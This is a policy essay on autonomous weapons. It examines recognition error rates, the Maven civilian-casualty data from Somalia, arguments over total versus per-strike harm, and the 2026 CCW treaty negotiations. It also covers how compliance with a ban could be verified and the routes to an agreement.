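A program can do well in a test and badly in a war even if nothing about it changes. Suppose it recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 5% of civilian lorries for military ones. If a test uses equal numbers of both, 95% of the lorries it picks out will be military. But in a town where 20 lorries in 1,000 are military, it will pick out 19 of those and 49 civilian ones, so only 28% of the lorries it picks out will be military. To get back to 95%, it would have to mistake only about one civilian lorry in 1,000.

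Mud, smoke and camouflage would probably lower its accuracy further. Few figures are public. Those for the Chinese image software that Heller cites, for drones in Ukraine and for Lavender measure different things, and none comes with an error rate for people working on the same targets, so we can't use them to judge whether the machine did better than people.

### The figures from Somalia

The most detailed recent figures on AI and civilian deaths concern Project Maven, a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. American forces began using its image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars. In the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes, which killed at least 25 civilians. In the two years afterwards, it recorded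 153, which killed at least 79.

The minimum number of deaths per strike therefore rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes alone would therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate for the other 19.

This does not show that Maven caused any of the deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. According to The Intercept (2019), an Amnesty International report blamed this broader mandate for creating the conditions for incidents like the killing of three civilian men on 12 November 2017. American forces began using Maven in Somalia weeks after that killing. The investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), concludes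 only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

No public study compares the civilian deaths caused by autonomous weapons with those caused by soldiers or piloted weapons doing the same job. The known attacks in which software chose a target on the ground are too few to yield a rate of civilian deaths. The Pentagon said that Maven had helped identify targets for some strikes in Iraq, and later admitted one civilian casualty from them, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. One known case can't establish a rate either, especially since the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified. A fair comparison would need many attacks on similar targets, under the same rules, with independent investigators counting the dead.

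### Lower harm per strike and higher total harm

Russell replies that even if autonomous weapons caused less civilian harm per strike, they could cause more overall. Many more civilians could die if armies used the weapons more often, or if other groups used them against other targets and in more confusing surroundings.

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 500 in total. If autonomous weapons reduced the average to 0.2, the same number of strikes would kill 200. But if the army carried out more than 2,500 strikes with these weapons, it would kill more than 500 civilians. In general, if the number of strikes increases by a larger factor than the deaths per strike decrease, total deaths rise.

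| Situation | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Autonomous weapons, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Autonomous weapons, break-even point | 2,500 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Autonomous weapons, four times as many strikes | 4,000 | 0.2 | 800 |
| 1,000 careful strikes, and 400 by another force that kills one civilian per strike | 1,400 | 0.43 | 600 |

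An increase of two and a half times in the number of strikes is quite plausible. Strikes in Somalia rose 2.4 times, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI, and CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the pace of strikes on Iran. Weapons that need no pilots would also remove the limit that the number of pilots places on strikes.

The last row of the table may be the most realistic, because cheap weapons spread. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, found that more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have drones. The study covered six conflict areas, including Sudan, Gaza and Ukraine, and in several of them drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths. People pilot most of these drones, so this is not evidence about autonomy. But supporters of piloted drones also argued that the drones would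 spare civilians, and Russell describes the case for autonomous weapons as an extension of that argument.

The calculation leaves out what the extra strikes replace. Fewer civilians might die if an army sent 3,000 more drones instead of shelling a town, or if the extra strikes ended the war sooner. Russell doubts that wars work like that, because he thinks they end when one side finds the death and destruction unbearable. If so, an army whose strikes do less damage may carry out more of them. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

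Anderson and Waxman object to a similar argument, that weapons which spare soldiers and civilians make governments more willing to fight. They say that withholding such weapons to restrain political leaders treats the people in danger as "hostages". They also point out that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities, and that politics and diplomacy affect the number of wars far more than the available weapons do. The hostage charge is fair against anyone who wants to keep war bloody as a deterrent, but less fair against Russell, who opposes the weapons because he expects them to kill more civilians in total. If he is right, a ban would protect those civilians, so the disagreement is mainly about the weapons' effects.

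### O'Connell's reply and the choice of target

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that the American case starts too late, because it concerns how weapons perform once a war has begun. The UN Charter generally prohibits force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. If a use of force breaks that rule, O'Connell writes, it is irrelevant how well the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

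"Irrelevant" is too strong, because the law of war protects civilians whichever side is the aggressor, and people in an invaded city have good reason to care how accurate the invader's weapons are. But she is right that a figure for deaths per strike leaves out deaths in wars that would not have happened without the weapons. Even Heller, who defends the weapons, concedes that they could make it easier to go to war.

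O'Connell also worries that weapons that learn could choose targets nobody intended. She imagines a weapon that is sent to attack Islamic State but learns to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because Iran's government also calls them terrorists. The ICRC would already prohibit weapons whose effects people could not predict, and simpler weapons such as the Harpy do not rewrite their own target lists. This part of her argument therefore supports banning some autonomous weapons better than banning all of them.

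An attack can also hit exactly what the weapon's user intended and still be unlawful. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States said the key issue was ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That reliability protects civilians when the commander means to obey the law, but it makes a weapon more dangerous when used by a commander who doesn't.

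The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may be an example. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, and that better recognition would not have changed that.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that during the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, the Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it.

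### Deliberate misuse

Some users do not want a weapon that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy on the 2024 test near Bakhmut, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the chosen area. Such an attack may be lawful if the army has made sure that only enemy soldiers are there. But these drones are the opposite of the patient robot that Arkin imagined, and they would kill everyone in a village if launched at one.

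Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians, including revenge, punishment and ethnic hatred, and says that such thinking is alien to AI. But this would do little to protect civilians, because a machine without these motives can still carry out an order from a person who has them. McAvoy and colleagues write that in many cases the civilian population is itself the target. Some soldiers refuse orders to attack civilians, but an autonomous weapon would carry them out unless its owners had installed something like the ethical governor and left it switched on.

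### Regulating use, defending, and calling off attacks

Most defenders of autonomous weapons accept that armies should limit how they use them. Arkin supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, and expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". Arkin's examples elsewhere include room clearing, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. Anderson and Waxman would begin in places with few or no civilians and give the weapons simple rules, such as not firing if anyone is within a set distance of the target. The software would then have to detect people but not judge who they were or how many deaths a target was worth.

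These limits resemble those the ICRC wants for weapons that attack objects. The main differences are that Arkin's robots could target people, and that Anderson and Waxman would rely on national rules and shared norms instead of a treaty. National rules mostly bind governments that already want to be careful, and Anderson and Waxman themselves warn that an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. They expect someone to sell a weapon that shoots at whatever is firing and cannot take account of bystanders. That prediction supports Russell's worry about other users at least as much as it supports their own approach.

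The case for autonomy is strongest in defence against rockets and missiles. The target is plainly hostile, nobody is on board, and a delay can kill people on the ground. The American submission adds that shooting down a rocket gives commanders time to consider their response, so they are less likely to fire back at once into a populated area.

Software could also be allowed to call off an attack but not to start one. If a pilot chose a lorry as the target, jamming then cut the link, and a bus pulled up beside the lorry, the drone would break off. If officers chose 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly, and the software stopped 60% of the attacks on wrong targets and 5% of those on correct ones, mistaken strikes would fall from 50 to 20, and the army would lose about 48 strikes on correct targets. Because a person still chose each target, this would probably not count as an autonomous weapon,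 so the two-tier approach would allow it.

The army would lose some strikes, because an enemy could protect its lorries by parking them beside buses. The law of war forbids this, but it happens anyway, and commanders who lost too many strikes this way would be tempted to switch the software off. The software would also have to recognise a bus in the last few seconds of flight, but anyone who thinks machines can recognise targets well enough to choose them should expect them to recognise buses too.

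## The treaty talks and what a ban could enforce

Governments disagree about whether international law should limit how armies use autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they put off the decision until 2028.

### From 2014 to the mandate of 2023

Starting in 2014, the parties to the CCW held three informal meetings on the subject before handing it to the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles. These confirmed that existing law applies and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do, but they created no new obligations. At the 2021 review conference, supporters of a treaty could not get the consensus needed to start negotiating one.

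In 2023 the parties asked the Group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so governments with opposite aims could work on the same text. The Group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed.

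The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour.

### The last hours of the experts' talks

The Group adopted its final report, including the agreed definition of the weapons, on 4 September 2026. That day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late deletions from a draft that most countries supported. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

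The Washington Post later described how the two countries changed the text. According to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, which relays the Post's account, each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting and rewrote passages faster than smaller delegations could respond. In the last 15 hours, they removed three things:

- wording that required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner
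- provisions on ethical considerations
- a requirement that a person review targets selected by AI before an attack

The third deletion is the most relevant to nominal approval, in which an officer approves whatever the software proposes. The deleted duty to review machine-selected targets might have applied to some of these systems. But unless the text also said what a review must include, an army could have met the requirement with a 20-second check.

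This account comes from anonymous sources, and neither government answered the Post's questions. The June draft did call for a human assessment of legal obligations, so it contained the kind of wording that was reportedly removed. Human Rights Watch complained that the final report did not reflect all the experts' progress, but still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Campaigners had good reason to take that view, because rejecting the report would have left them without an agreed text to build on.

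### The October vote and the November conference

On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), in a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International.

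The resolution that 163 countries voted for did not say that the instrument should be binding, so the vote does not show how many of them want a treaty. A better measure is the campaign's own count during the November conference, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though it includes states that were only open to the idea. The two numbers differ partly because the CCW has 128 parties, while all 193 UN members can vote in the committee.

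Delegates had two timetables to consider before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days, split evenly between 2027 and 2028.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally to get around Russia's veto. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Most states began the week in favour of Schialer's plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan changed as its supporters tried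 to win over Russia and the United States.

| When | What states would do | What supporters had given up |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | A protocol as the agreed goal |
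| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions | Any commitment to binding rules |
| 3.30 a.m. on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument | The word "negotiate", and any mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

States adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. The Group of Governmental Experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, saying the process should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate. This division matches the two-tier approach, which the mandate no longer mentions.

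The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now produce an instrument instead of a list of its possible elements. But the campaign had said beforehand that a mandate without a specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources" and that states should reject it. The states that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving with nothing.

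### Who blocked a binding mandate

News reports differ about who was to blame. Jurist, a legal news site, blames the United States and Russia, as does Løvold. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reposts a passage from a Swissinfo report, and that passage names only the United States among the opponents. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition but adds that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia.

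Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian gave the most favourable account of the American role. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports them as saying that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Thöni said only that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", without naming them.

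Most of these accounts are compatible, because a government can oppose a treaty without vetoing it. Several governments opposed binding rules, and Russia apparently did most to block the 2 a.m. text on the last night. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the text if Russia had. Three weeks earlier, the United States had voted against a resolution calling for much the same thing. Because Russia vetoed the text, the United States and other reluctant governments did not have to say whether they would accept it.

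### What governments want

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines and wants each state to impose its own controls. It argues that the law of war already provides a framework. Russia makes the same legal argument and adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

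The Guardian listed China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, but China defined unacceptable weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described them as weapons that are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China would give up very little by accepting a ban on weapons with all five features, because few armies would want a weapon they could not stop.

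Britain has argued that existing international law is sufficient, and it did not join the 50 states, led by Ireland, that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. France and Germany did join, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). But by the end of the conference, France was proposing a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The Guardian put both countries with Britain among those that resisted a new law. France and Germany may have changed their minds or been looking for a compromise that Russia and the United States would accept.

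The Guardian counted Ukraine among the states open to a protocol, even though Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets. A two-tier treaty would still allow most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones, which follow a target that a pilot has picked. If Russia also accepted the treaty, Ukraine could gain more from the limits on Russian drones than it lost from the limits on its own.

The seven states that proposed a treaty argue that the laws of war were not designed for machines that select targets. Brazil's delegate added that the weapons were already in use and that the rules were late. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* reports that in August the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general warned of a race to develop the weapons and said the world was dangerously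 close to letting machines choose people as targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American officials can point to the Pentagon's own policy as an example of national control. Besides its rules on human judgement and review by senior officials, Directive 3000.09 sets several practical requirements:

- Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes.
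- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further instructions.
- Operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing, and switch it on and off.
- Anyone who authorises or directs an attack must follow the law of war, applicable treaties and the rules of engagement.
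- A semi-autonomous drone that loses its radio link must not choose a new target by itself.

These are sensible requirements, and some are stricter than anything left in the September report. The Post noted that the wording removed in Geneva resembled parts of the American directive. This suggests that the United States objected less to the standards than to an international commitment to follow them.

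The directive binds only the American military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but it had not released a new version by late September. A CCW protocol would be harder to abandon, because a state has to give a year's notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting ends.

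### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range. Autonomy is harder to inspect because it depends mostly on software, and an update can turn a lawful drone into a banned one without changing how it looks.

An inspector could ask to read the software, but an army has good reason to refuse, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could learn to disguise them. A less intrusive method is to compare a digital fingerprint of the installed program with that of an approved version, which would reveal a change without revealing the code. But this would work only for the drones the army chose to present, and only on the day of the inspection.

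Human approval is even harder to inspect. Officers may use the same screen and press the same button whether they study a target for 20 minutes or approve it without looking. They may also take more care while an inspector is visiting the command post.

| Check | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which software the weapon ran, who approved each target and how long they took | Whether the approver examined anything, and attacks the army never recorded |
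| Test records | How often the weapon is wrong, and how many planted errors its reviewers catch | Performance in other conditions or after an update |
| Design limits | Weight, flight time, or a physical barrier between the computer and the weapon's release | Changes made after the inspection |
| Export rules | Sales of complete weapons and unusually large orders of parts | Weapons made at home, copied software and ordinary consumer parts |

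Logs are useful only if an army can't secretly alter them after a scandal. The army could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log without revealing the contents. If investigators later obtained the log, they could recalculate the fingerprint, which would differ if even one entry had been changed. This check would not expose an entry that was false from the start. A drone also usually destroys its own records when it explodes, and jamming may stop it from sending them back first.

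Testing an autonomous weapon takes many trials. If a weapon correctly identifies its target in 299 out of 299 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%. This is because a weapon with a 1% error rate would pass all 299 only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). An army that updates its software every month would need 299 new trials every month. Software can also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions checks.

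Design limits, such as a minimum weight or Russell's proposed air gap, are the easiest to verify. But an army could store the cheap modules that let drones finish an attack by themselves, then install them when war began.

**Export rules** would work best against large sales of finished weapons. They would do less to control the supply of components, as the Nvidia computers in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia show.

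The checks are more useful together, because a country that built a million banned weapons would have to hide the factory orders, the tests, the training of its soldiers and the attacks. Hiding an unlawful software setting on a few hundred drones would be much easier. Treaty inspectors are therefore more likely to detect the mass production that Russell fears than to detect an army that lets its officers approve targets carelessly.

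A treaty can still matter without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and the ICRC counts it as a success, though few armies badly wanted those lasers. A rule against using autonomous weapons to target people would depend mainly on evidence collected after attacks, as much of the law of war does. Investigators would need wreckage, witnesses and sometimes the weapon's code to prove that no person had chosen the victim.

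### Four routes to an agreement

The talks in Geneva are only one way to make rules for these weapons.

| Route | Who could block it | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CCW protocol | Any of the 128 parties | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Russia or the United States can refuse again in 2028 |
| A General Assembly treaty | A large enough minority of states | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | The main military powers need not join |
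| A treaty among willing states | Only the participants | Landmine ban, 1997 | Major powers would probably stay away from the start |
| Limits on proliferation | Any major producer | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The strongest armies would keep the weapons |

A CCW protocol has the best chance of including the major powers, so many states are willing to wait for it. But the parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, and the rule that blocked them in November will still apply in 2028.

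The Arms Trade Treaty suggests how the next two years could still be useful. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020, and the United States signed but never ratified it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise use the CCW to work out a detailed text and take it to the Assembly if one or two states block it. They would have to resist weakening the text to win votes they might never get, as they did in November.

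The campaign against landmines left the CCW after the parties agreed only on weak restrictions in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban, and 122 of them signed it 14 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who helped negotiate later treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that 15 months is enough. Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. A strong treaty agreed without Russia, the United States or China could set a standard quickly, but it would not directly limit the armies buying the most drones.

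### Robert Trager's proposal

Robert Trager, a political scientist from Los Angeles, answered Russell by proposing non-proliferation, with security guarantees for countries that go without autonomous weapons.

His plan appeals to the interest that Russell thinks great powers should recognise in keeping cheap and deadly weapons away from terrorists and weaker rivals. It also requires less inspection of the armies that would resist inspection most. But it would not restrict how those armies use the weapons, so it does not answer the objections based on dignity or responsibility.

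The plan also needs cooperation from many countries besides the major powers. Turkey, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all make military drones, and a buyer refused by one could turn to another.

The security guarantees may be the least credible part of the proposal. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A country asked to give up autonomous weapons while a hostile neighbour keeps them would want a firmer promise, probably a military alliance, which the major powers would offer to very few countries. The proposal is more realistic as a set of controls on large exports, which governments could adopt alongside a ban.

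### Whether a ban binds only those who obey it

A common objection to any ban is that careful armies would give up the weapons while Russia, terrorists and others kept them. Recent history partly supports this objection. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty against them. Russia never joined the landmine ban and has used mines widely in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, began leaving that ban because they thought obeying it made them less safe.

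The landmine ban also affected countries outside it. The United States never joined, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for many years, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The open trade in these mines almost disappeared, and members destroyed more than 55 million from their stockpiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly make them harder to buy, because companies in member states could not sell them. It would do less to stop a large country that makes its own.

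How much an army would lose by complying depends on what the treaty bans. Under the two-tier approach, it would mainly give up weapons that target people and weapons that search for targets among civilians. That could put an army with few soldiers and pilots at a disadvantage, especially against infantry, but a much smaller one than losing all AI-guided drones.

The objection that a ban would restrain only those who choose to follow it applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. Voluntary guidelines have the same weakness, and existing law has not stopped Russian pilots from hunting civilians in Kherson. The objection is a reason to worry about the military balance, and perhaps to let states withdraw if an enemy gains an advantage by breaking the rules, but it does not support choosing the guidelines that the United States proposed in Geneva over a ban.
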